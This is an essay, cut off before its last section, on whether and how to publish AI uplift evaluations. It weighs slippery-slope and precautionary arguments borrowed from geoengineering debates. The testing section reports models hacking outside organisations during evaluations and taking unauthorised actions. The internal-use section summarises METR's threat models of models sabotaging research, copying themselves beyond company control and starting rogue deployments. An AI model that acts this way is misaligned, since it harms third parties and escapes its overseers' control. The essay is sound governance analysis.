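# Publishing dangerous-capability evaluations: the development-deployment distinction and slippery-slope arguments

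## What is an uplift evaluation, and what is in dispute about publishing one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help someone do it. Most test for the ability to attack computer systems or to make chemical or biological weapons. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all run these tests on the companies' most advanced models, and the companies publish some of what they find. People disagree about how much they should publish. Detailed results let outsiders check a company's safety claims, but they may also help someone who wants to do harm. Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about research into geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), and Daniel Callies's work on that debate gives the clearest statement of the two arguments that matter most here.

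Before releasing a new model, a company may run a trial and find that volunteers do better at a dangerous task with the model than with an internet connection alone. The company can retrain the model, restrict who may use it or hold it back. It must also decide how much to tell the public, from nothing to a full scientific paper. Amazon has been in roughly this position. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a pre-release model on planning tasks in four weapons domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). The model crossed the team's threshold in one domain, and the company retrained it, updated its filters and tested it again before the paper came out.

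### The terms

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines frontier models as those that come close to, or exceed, the average ability of the most capable existing models, and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Novelty matters because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons.

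A list of skills doesn't specify when a skill becomes dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno writes that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. On this view, danger depends on who is using the model. A novice without materials or a laboratory may gain little from good advice, while a well-equipped group may need only the advice.

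Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. An uplift evaluation measures this for a dangerous task, or a safer stand-in for one, usually by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how several organisations use "uplift" in their documents. RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, in a comparison with no human participants. The word also implies a gain, but some of these studies find that people with the model do no better, so Paskov, Wei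 and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials

Evaluators have other ways to look for dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published a taxonomy of biological safety tests that distinguishes three methods.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded by a computer. It is easy to repeat and makes models comparable, but it measures only what the model can answer, not what a person could do with the answer. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and probe the model interactively. This is a good way to find unexpected problems and holes in a model's defences, but a poor way to estimate how much the model helps people in general, because there is normally no comparison group. Gupta and colleagues write that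 red-teaming can prove that a dangerous output exists without showing a systematic effect across a population.

Only the controlled trial measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers also cannot simply rerun it for a new model, as they could with a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people.

### How a trial works

Researchers first have to find participants. They cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals and sometimes experts as stand-ins. Amazon's team wanted people with a little relevant training, which for most of the domains meant at least one college course in the subject but no completed degree in it. The team invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 ended up in the study. Nobody knows how well such volunteers imitate a motivated attacker, and any mismatch could make the estimate of uplift too high or too low.

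Researchers next assign participants to groups. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets the model. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so a difference in results can be attributed to the model. Experience with chatbots needs particular care. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice may show little uplift just because they don't know how to use the tool, and that the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

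The control group works without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Cheating is easier than in most drug trials, because participants can open another chatbot in their browser. Researchers have proposed using locked-down laptops and offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules and the team can drop their data.

Both groups then attempt the same task, which is a safe stand-in for the harmful one, such as writing a plan or doing harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Amazon's participants wrote plans, and nobody carried one out. The stand-in has to be narrow enough to study, so a trial that finds no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome has not examined the other routes.

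Experts score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it. In the Amazon study, four to six specialists rated each plan, some for its technical content and others for its practical feasibility. Participants know whether they are using a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

Finally, the researchers compare the difference between the groups with a threshold, which they should set before seeing any data. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The difference also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve a plan they already had.

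### An invented trial

Suppose 80 people take part, 40 with the model and 40 with the internet only. Twelve succeed with the model and eight without it.

The success rates are 12/40 = 30% with the model and 8/40 = 20% without it. The ratio is 1.5, so a company could report that people with the model were 50% more likely to succeed. The difference is 10 percentage points, so it could also report one extra success for every ten people given access. Both statements are true, but a reader who sees only one can easily get the wrong impression. Rates of 3% and 2% would give the same ratio, with a difference of only one percentage point.

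The larger trouble is chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/40) ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to each side, from about −9 to +29 points. The same calculation for the ratio gives a range from about 0.7 to 3.3. These data therefore fit a model that gets in people's way slightly, and they also fit one that triples their success. If the model made no difference whatever, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, in about 44 trials out of 100.

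If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a trial of this size would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 290 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level, 0.5%, for new causal claims, which raises the requirement to about 500 per group. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median had 110 participants in total.

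A small trial is therefore weak evidence that the model is dangerous, and equally weak evidence for an inability claim, meaning a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability. "We found no statistically significant uplift" would accurately summarize the invented trial, but it would reassure people without good reason.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use the model instead of running formal hypothesis tests. The team reached this view after trying to run volunteers through a laboratory protocol, reasoning that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such a study. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's procedure, where crossing a preset threshold led to retraining and retesting before wider deployment. Description can explain why a model helps, but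 a company that bases decisions on a threshold also needs to know how reliable its measurement is.

### Which version of the model?

A published result also depends on whether the model that participants used had safeguards, which are measures to stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous requests. Safeguards include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biological evaluations take place after the model's main training and before the developer adds safeguards.

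Evaluators test models without safeguards because safeguards can fail when users find ways around them. A test with safeguards on may show only that the model refuses, not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, recommends testing both with and without safeguards. It also notes that on two such benchmarks, the version of OpenAI's o1 model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. This suggests that producing an unrestricted version can itself damage performance, so testing that version may not show the model at its strongest.

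An uplift evaluation requires elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools such as web search, keep the best of several attempts, or train the model further on relevant material. Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so outsiders can't learn much from a low score published without a description of the elicitation.

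When this information reaches the public, it is mostly through a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. These reports often give little detail about method. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that a reader often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM standard and found that none gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have to withdraw its conclusion.

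### What there is to publish

"Publishing the evaluation" can mean very different things. The invented trial would yield at least six separable items.

| Item | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| That a test was run | It ran a controlled trial of this model on a dangerous task before release |
| Headline result | 30% succeeded with the model and 20% without it |
| Breakdown by step | The stages of the task where the model helped, and those where people still failed |
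| Method | Who took part, how long they had, what the control group could use, how experts scored the work |
| Elicitation technique | The prompts, tools or further training that brought out the model's best performance |
| Transcripts | The participants' full exchanges with the model |

A company can release some of these and withhold the rest, and it can share different items with different audiences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides similar material between the general public, trusted networks of experts and a small private circle. The most visible disagreement was over elicitation. Many of the experts consulted wanted it public, but they did not reach a consensus, and the Forum assigned the details to trusted networks. A critic needs to know how a dangerous capability was brought out to check the result, but publishing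 that information would also let an attacker try the same thing on a similar model.

The usual terms for such risks come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is a narrower case, in which the risk comes from drawing attention to a possibility, even without new details. Transcripts with working instructions would clearly be an information hazard. The headline result contains no instructions, but it could still be an attention hazard, because an attacker could learn from it that the model is worth trying.

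Defenders of this work argue that measuring a dangerous capability, or even training a model that has it, does not settle whether anyone will deploy the model. They add that publishing the results helps developers and governments decide well whether to deploy it.

Critics of the development-deployment distinction say that development leads to deployment, because a capability that has been measured attracts funding, competitors and customers, and each step makes the next harder to refuse. If they are right, anyone who fears deployment has a reason to object to the research and its publication from the start.

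## What are the modest and decisive slippery-slope arguments?

The critics are making a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a step that may be harmless in itself on the grounds that it will lead to something bad. Often the fear is about what other people will do. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) quotes a definition by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, which covers any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision you oppose. For example, a gun owner may not object to a gun register in itself but still oppose it because it might lead to a ban.

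Walton wants a narrower definition, because otherwise the label could fit any warning about consequences, including the list of side effects on a medicine bottle. He argues that in a true slippery slope, people lose the ability to stop at some point between the first step and the disaster. Nobody can say in advance where that point is, because the area in between is vague.

### Are these arguments fallacies?

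Logic textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Jefferson (2014) replies that only some slippery-slope arguments are fallacious, and distinguishes logical ones from empirical ones.

A logical slippery-slope argument is about what we commit ourselves to by accepting the first step. Sometimes the claim is that the first and last steps are alike in every way that matters, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. This is an appeal to consistency, and it succeeds only if the steps are in fact alike in those ways. Other logical arguments get from the first step to the last through a series of tiny changes, none of which seems to matter. This reasoning is invalid. A speed limit of 32 miles an hour might be just as good as one of 30, but it doesn't follow that a limit of 90 would be.

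An empirical slippery-slope argument is a prediction that if we do A, B will follow at some point, and B is very bad. Nothing is wrong with this form of reasoning, but a particular argument can fail because B is unlikely or not as bad as the speaker thinks. The argument against geoengineering research is empirical, so calling it a slippery slope does not refute it.

Whether a slide is likely depends on the case. Jefferson looks for groups that are already working towards the end point, and for signs that people will get used to each change or have trouble telling one case from the next. An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how habit and confusion can work together. Experts accepted van Meegeren's increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a body of work that already included his earlier forgeries. The poor quality of the latest ones became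 obvious only when the experts set all the forgeries aside.

This mechanism has some experimental support. Jefferson reports a study in which people decided whether a region deserved protected status, based on the number of wild animal species living there. People who had turned a region down tended to change their minds when they heard that a region with a similar number had received the status. Moral cases rarely come with numbers that make them so easy to compare, so the result is only suggestive.

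One would expect an empirical slippery-slope argument to get stronger as the slide gets more likely and the end point gets worse. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave 60 psychology students short arguments on topics such as identity cards and euthanasia, varying how probable the bad outcome seemed and how bad it was. As expected, the students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more probable, and also when it was worse.

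Jefferson notes that a likeness between A and B makes a slide from A to B more probable, but also makes it harder to maintain that A is fine and B is wrong. Someone who finds the argument convincing may in fact object to A, and should then say so and defend that objection. The philosopher Thomas Douglas goes further and argues that if later generations will accept B, this is some evidence that B is acceptable. Jefferson answers that many people who make these arguments worry that others who already have different values will get their way, not that values will change.

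This complication matters little for geoengineering, because nobody expects the public to confuse a computer model of the atmosphere with aircraft spraying particles into it. Critics fear that research will create organisations and interests that push for deployment, and they can fear this even if they see nothing wrong with the research itself.

LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, grants that some slippery-slope arguments are cogent but thinks it wise to avoid them anyway. He argues that talk of a slope adds nothing when you have good evidence that A leads to B, since you can simply present that evidence, and that it hides the lack of evidence when you have none. Suppose a counsellor tells an alcoholic who has been sober for two years not to have even one drink at an office party. This is good advice because of what happened the last few times the alcoholic tried to have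 just one.

LaFollette also cites a historical example, in which a Protestant preacher in the United States opposed abolition by warning that a black man might become the next governor, and that others might become legislators and judges. Small steps can lead to large changes, but the preacher was wrong to think that this change would be bad. A slippery-slope argument assumes that the end point is wrong, which is often what is in dispute.

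LaFollette mostly objects that slippery-slope arguments are vague and rest on unexamined premises. These objections don't count against a slippery-slope argument written out in full, with evidence for each premise.

### Callies's two arguments

Callies writes about stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting tiny particles, usually of sulphur, into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, Clark gives cost estimates of 2 to 10 billion dollars a year, compared with trillions for a global move to renewable energy. The injections could disrupt rainfall, and if a war or a disaster stopped them suddenly, temperatures would probably rise rapidly to where they would have been without them. Clark has not come across any scientist or policymaker who wants to deploy the technology in the next few years, so the present dispute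 is about research.

Critics of geoengineering research say that it creates institutional momentum, because scientists want their projects to continue, people like to justify money they have already spent, and even harmless early work creates a group with an interest in the next stage. *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research* (Callies, 2019) examines this objection at length. *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, a shorter piece Callies published the same year, splits it into two arguments.

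The modest slippery-slope argument runs:

1. If we research aerosol injection, the research will lead to deployment.
2. There are serious moral reasons against deploying it.
3. So we ought not to research it.

The decisive slippery-slope argument differs in one word:

1. If we research aerosol injection, the research will lead to deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deploying it.
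3. So we ought not to research it.

A serious reason is one that a sensible person would have to take into account. Reasons against doing something are decisive when they outweigh all the reasons for doing it. For instance, there are serious reasons against cutting a patient open, but they are not decisive when the patient has appendicitis.

Callies accepts the second premise of the modest argument, since deployment might show hubris or a lack of respect for nature, and it might have harmful side effects. But he denies that the conclusion follows. In a world that has already failed to deal with climate change, every available option may have serious reasons against it. We need to compare those reasons to know whether we should avoid deployment.

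Callies thinks the decisive argument has no such gap. If its premises were true, we would have to accept its conclusion, but he doubts both premises.

He doubts that research will lead to deployment because research often fails to produce a usable technology, and because governments can decline to use a technology they have, for which he gives historical examples. He is arguing against the strong claim that research unavoidably leads to deployment. A few counterexamples are enough to refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that research makes deployment more likely.

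On the second premise, Callies distinguishes between deploying aerosol injection now and ever deploying it. He thinks there are decisive reasons against deploying it now, since scientists know little about its effects and the worst of climate change has not arrived. But the research is meant to prepare for a possible later deployment, so the argument works only if there are decisive reasons never to deploy. Similarly, a surgeon can have decisive reasons not to operate while the disease is mild and the operation untested, but no decisive reasons to rule out operating later.

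An objection to the technology itself, regardless of its effects, could show that deployment would always be wrong. Some critics claim, for example, that aerosol injection is inherently incompatible with democracy, though Callies and his co-authors doubt this. Most other objections depend on effects that are not yet known, in circumstances nobody can foresee. Callies remarks that more research may be the only way to find out whether those effects count against deployment.

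This is a good reply to someone who is merely unsure whether deployment would be wrong. It is weaker against someone who expects the research programme to distort the decision, because people with an interest in continuing the programme might not look hard for bad news, or might not act on it.

Callies takes that danger seriously. He concludes that the slippery-slope argument cannot justify a moratorium on research but does show a need for regulation. When he wrote, no regulatory body oversaw geoengineering research. The rules could require a panel to agree unanimously before a project moves from the laboratory to field trials. One team of researchers could look for the best way to develop and deploy the technology while another looked for flaws in their work. He thinks the most important measure would be a formal role for the public, as a check on insiders who fail to stop research when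 they should.

### What the decisive argument leaves out

Callies concedes too much when he says that the premises of the decisive argument would establish its conclusion, because the argument needs at least two more premises.

The argument works only if not doing the research would prevent the deployment. Suppose two countries can each develop aerosol injection, and one will deploy it whatever the other does. If the other country gives up its research, it loses whatever it would have learned, and the deployment happens anyway. The argument rests on a comparison between a world with both research and deployment and a world with neither, but the second world may not be achievable.

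Clark makes a related point about solar geoengineering. Clark thinks many people are too quick to conclude that research should not go ahead if it would prompt politicians to cut emissions more slowly. Without the research, powerful interests would still delay the cuts, and future governments would have no quick way to reduce the damage. Clark says we should compare the worlds with and without research, but does not say which is better.

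The decisive argument also needs the premise that the research has too little value apart from deployment to outweigh the harm from deployment. In a hypothetical case, deployment would do 10 units more harm than good, so the reasons against it are decisive, but the research would bring 15 units of benefit in other ways. The research would then leave the world 5 units better off, even if deployment were certain to follow.

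Some opponents of research see no such benefit. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* describes people who are convinced that deployment could never be acceptable and therefore see no reason to study it. That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a government that would never spray anything might still want to detect another country's spraying and predict its effect on rainfall. McKinnon says in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that some researchers also expect the work to teach them about clouds, but adds that there may be other ways to learn the same things.

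An opponent could refuse to weigh benefits against harms in this way, perhaps because they think deployment would violate people's rights and no amount of knowledge about clouds could make up for that. This position is respectable, but it adds a premise that needs its own defence.

Who "we" are also matters. Clark observes that a fossil-fuel executive cannot coherently treat the future misconduct of fossil-fuel executives as a fixed fact, since she is one of the people who could behave differently. Similarly, a scientist who expects a government to misuse a technology can plan around the misuse, but the government can decide not to misuse it. The government might still have a reason to stop the research if it does not trust its successors.

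### Weighing the risk

The modest argument gives us some reason not to do the research, but it does not prove that we ought not to do it. If research makes deployment more likely, and there are serious reasons against deployment, those reasons also count against the research, to a degree that depends on how much more likely it makes deployment. Corner and colleagues quote the philosopher Nils Holtug to the same effect, and point out that decision theory recommends this when it tells us to multiply how good or bad an outcome is by its probability.

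For the research decision, the comparison needs three quantities:

- Δp is the probability of a bad deployment if the research goes ahead, minus its probability if the research does not.
- H is the harm that a bad deployment would do.
- B is the benefit of the research apart from any deployment, in the same units as H.

The risk rules out the research if

Δp × H > B.

Suppose a bad deployment would cause 1,000 units of harm and the research would bring 20 units of benefit. If the research adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a bad deployment, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 20, so the research should not go ahead. If it adds only 1 point, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the research is worth doing. The expected harm equals the benefit when the research adds 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

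The formula accounts for both missing premises. B is the value of the research apart from deployment. Δp reflects whether abstaining would prevent deployment, because it is the difference between the probabilities of a bad deployment with and without the research. If those probabilities are 30% and 29%, the research adds 1 percentage point. Multiplying the harm by the full 30% would give 300 and wrongly attribute to the research a risk that mostly existed without it.

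Δp can even be negative. Supporters of geoengineering research argue that without it, a desperate government might deploy an untested technology. McKinnon replies that a well-tested technology could be more dangerous in the hands of a ruthless regime, because it would be more likely to work. If the supporters are right about the overall effect, avoiding a bad deployment is a reason to do the research.

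Regulation can also change whether a programme should go ahead. If a review panel cut the added probability from 5 percentage points to 1, a programme that should have been stopped could proceed, provided the panel's own drawbacks came to no more than 10 units. A slippery-slope argument can therefore justify oversight even when it fails to justify a moratorium, as Callies concludes.

Callies's distinction between "not now" and "never" requires adding a term to the formula, which counts only bad deployments. Research might also make a justified deployment possible. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a good deployment worth 400 units. This raises the expected benefit of research by 40 units to a total of 60, which exceeds the expected harm of 50 in the 5-point case. Anyone who thinks deployment could never be justified will leave this term out.

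These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Nobody knows whether a research programme raises the probability of a bad deployment by 1 percentage point or 5, and in the example that difference reverses the decision.

### Is a credible risk enough?

One response to this ignorance is to stop asking for a probability. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, thinks that Callies has refuted an uncharitable version of the argument. Hardly anyone can seriously believe that research makes deployment inevitable, Andow says, even though some critics have used words like "inexorable". He reads the critics as appealing to a precautionary principle, a rule for acting on threats before the evidence is complete. His version runs roughly as follows:

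1. There is a credible threat that a serious programme of geoengineering research, if unregulated, would build up momentum. The decision to deploy would then not respond properly to serious moral reasons against deployment, and the results would be catastrophic.
2. When something poses a credible threat of catastrophe, we should take precautions, which can include not doing it.
3. So we should not set up such a programme unless regulation can deal with the momentum.

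Callies's objections are much weaker against this argument. He shows that research need not lead to deployment, but a threat can be credible without being certain. Andow also doesn't need to show that deployment would always be wrong, only that there is a credible threat of a catastrophic deployment going ahead despite good reasons against it.

Andow's idea of momentum also changes what counts as evidence for it. The relevant cases are those in which serious moral objections were still unanswered when the time came to decide. The threat looks strong if decision-makers usually went ahead in such cases, and weak if they usually stopped. The number of technologies that went from research to deployment is weak evidence, because some were deployed after people had dealt with the moral objections, and some programmes ended because the money ran out, not because of those objections.

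In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reported low agreement on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow thinks the panel should instead have asked whether there was a credible threat of one.

Andow does not say how much evidence makes a threat credible, and he does not claim that this threat is credible. Some standards are very low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes David Resnik's view that we should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Resnik wants scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, but he allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it will almost certainly never happen.

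McKinnon uses a stricter test from the philosopher Henry Shue. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand the mechanism that would bring it about, the conditions for that mechanism must be accumulating, and prevention must not cost too much. The mechanism here is lock-in, where a society keeps a technology because abandoning it would be expensive, even though better options exist. McKinnon thinks researchers understand lock-in fairly well. She says it is far from settled whether the conditions for it are accumulating in geoengineering research.

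McKinnon's conclusion is close to Callies's, although she starts from precaution. She wants overseers to watch for signs of lock-in and to have the power to restrict research or shut it down, but she does not support a moratorium. She also argues that failing to set up this oversight would be wrong even if the outcome were good, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home without hurting anyone.

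An obvious objection to Andow's argument is that stopping research can also be dangerous. If warming turns out worse than expected, the world might badly need what the research would have provided, and that is also a credible threat of catastrophe. A principle that forbids anything carrying such a threat would then forbid both doing the research and not doing it. *Precautions & nature*, an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. LaFollette makes a similar point about nuclear power, arguing that refusing to build the plants also has consequences, some of which may be terrible.

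A more careful precautionary principle avoids the contradiction but gives less support to a ban. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that we should choose the option with the best worst case, but only when we can't reliably estimate the probabilities, the threats are realistic, and the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Giving up geoengineering research doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, because climate change could be catastrophic without that research.

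Precaution against "credible" risks still involves probability. Most defenders of precaution allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, since otherwise they would have to forbid almost everything. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that they must then treat some catastrophic risks, or some differences between them, as small enough to ignore. To do that, they need at least a rough idea of how large the risks are.

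A rough estimate of the probability may be enough, since McKinnon points out that we can sometimes know that a probability is above some level without knowing what it is. In the worked example, we only need to decide whether the added probability is above 2 percentage points, not whether it is 4 or 6. Evidence about who makes the decision, what they stand to gain and whether they have ever stopped a programme could sometimes settle that.

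This stops working when the harm is large enough. If the harm were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the balance point would fall from 2 percentage points to 0.02, or one chance in 5,000, and no study of institutions could establish whether the true figure was above or below that. An opponent might say that any risk of so terrible an outcome is too much. LaFollette answers that by this reasoning we should stop educating the poor in case it somehow leads to a nuclear meltdown. The severity of an outcome matters only once there is some evidence that the action could lead to it.

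Andow's argument is therefore strongest when its supporters can describe such a route and show that abstaining would be less dangerous. It can then justify conditions on research, and sometimes a halt until those conditions are in place. Justifying a permanent ban would require either the missing premises of the decisive argument or a reason to think no regulation could work.

Applied to dangerous AI capabilities, both arguments would have the premise that developing such a capability will lead to its deployment, and the conclusion that we therefore ought not to develop it. The modest argument's other premise would be that there are serious moral reasons against deploying it, while the decisive argument's would be that the reasons against deploying it outweigh all the reasons in favour.

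## Where does development end and deployment begin?

That premise treats development and deployment as two separate events, as they would be in geoengineering. Researchers produce papers, computer models and perhaps small field trials, while deployment would take a fleet of aircraft flying for years, and a government that changed its mind could ground them. Nuclear weapons also have clear steps, since a country with a design must still build the bomb before it can drop it.

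A trained AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to what people type. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough computing power, whether the company that trained the model or a thief, can put the model to use the same day.

A model may go through up to six stages, most of which make it available to more people than before, so there is no single moment of deployment.

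| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team training it, and anyone who steals the weights | It can delete its own copies, but not stolen ones |
| Testing | Employees, outside evaluators and trial participants | It can stop the test, but not reverse what the model did during it |
| Internal use | Employees, and AI agents working for them | It can stop the use, but the results remain |
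| Trusted access | Vetted partners, sometimes with fewer safeguards | It can withdraw access, but not what partners have learned |
| General release | Any customer or member of the public | It can withdraw the model, but not the answers people already have |
| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads the file | No |

### Training

METR, an independent research group that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can be dangerous even while the company is still training it and hardly anyone can use it. METR was responding to company safety policies and outside testing, including its own, that concentrated on checking models before public release. That approach suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a company that merely possesses a powerful model can endanger people who will never use it.

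METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before public release. Someone could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent anything that has already happened inside the company.

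METR considers training less reversible than internal use or public release. If a company takes a model offline or stops its employees from using it, the risk from that use ends. But someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist, even if the company stops training the model. Deleting the weights would remove the danger if nobody had already copied them, but the company would lose what it had paid for. METR compares training to research on dangerous pathogens, where we require strong security long before anyone deploys anything. This is an argument about what could happen, and METR does not support it with a record of past thefts.

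### Testing

Evaluators have to use a model to test it, and in 2026 several tests caused damage outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that this happened during safety testing, before release.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities.

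Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking incidents on an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company stopped external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks. It resumed with a new classifier that ends the task and alerts a human when a model tries to break out of the test. A better set-up cannot prevent every incident of this kind, because some tests need a live internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

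An uplift trial is less risky in this respect, since volunteers ask the model for help and the model does not usually act alone. But the volunteers are still using the model, and in Amazon's trial they used one the company had not yet released. Anyone who defends uplift evaluations by saying that development is not deployment should therefore admit that the trial is a small, supervised deployment and be ready to defend the supervision.

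### Internal use

A company can have a model for months before the public does. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post from techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

The best evidence on internal use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust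 against security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

These findings may be somewhat biased in the companies' favour. Any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing, and they could redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

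Internal use also speeds up the development of the next model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week METR investigation published in November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic had not released the models responsible. Employees using the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves less weight than the benchmark trend.

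Progress can speed up before the risk of catastrophe becomes high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The line between development and deployment is even less clear when a company uses one model to build the next, because it is deploying the first while developing the second. Even if the first model is never released to the public, it can still bring the next dangerous capability closer.

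### Trusted access and general release

Some people have good reasons to use a model with fewer safeguards, such as a vaccine researcher who may need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic (2026) describes, on its safety policy web page, an October 2024 plan to vet partners for this access by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their project is. The vetting is meant to make up for the weaker safeguards. It can fail if the company misjudges someone or if an outsider gains access to a partner's account, but the company knows who its partners are and can cut any of them off.

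General release gives access to people the developer cannot realistically vet. Some will look for ways around the safeguards, and a method that works may spread quickly. But the model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so the developer can still watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve its classifiers or withdraw the model. It can also halt a rollout partway. KTVU reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

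### Release of weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train it further until it no longer refuses. The developer can't see what users ask it. If the developer later takes the weights down, existing copies still work.

METR's point about theft therefore applies to everyone who downloads the weights. Each of them can do what a thief could, including modifying the model, and the developer cannot limit the harm by improving its defences later. If a developer intends from the start to publish the weights, deciding to train a model with a dangerous capability is almost the same as deciding to deploy that capability to the world.

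It is only "almost" such a decision because the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it, or test the finished model and decide not to publish it. Users of a very large model also need expensive hardware, and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to host it. But these checks either come before publication or depend on people other than the developer.

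If a company plans to publish a model's weights, testing the model with safeguards on is of little use. The relevant test measures what the model can do after a skilled person has removed the safeguards and trained it further.

### What safety frameworks require at each stage

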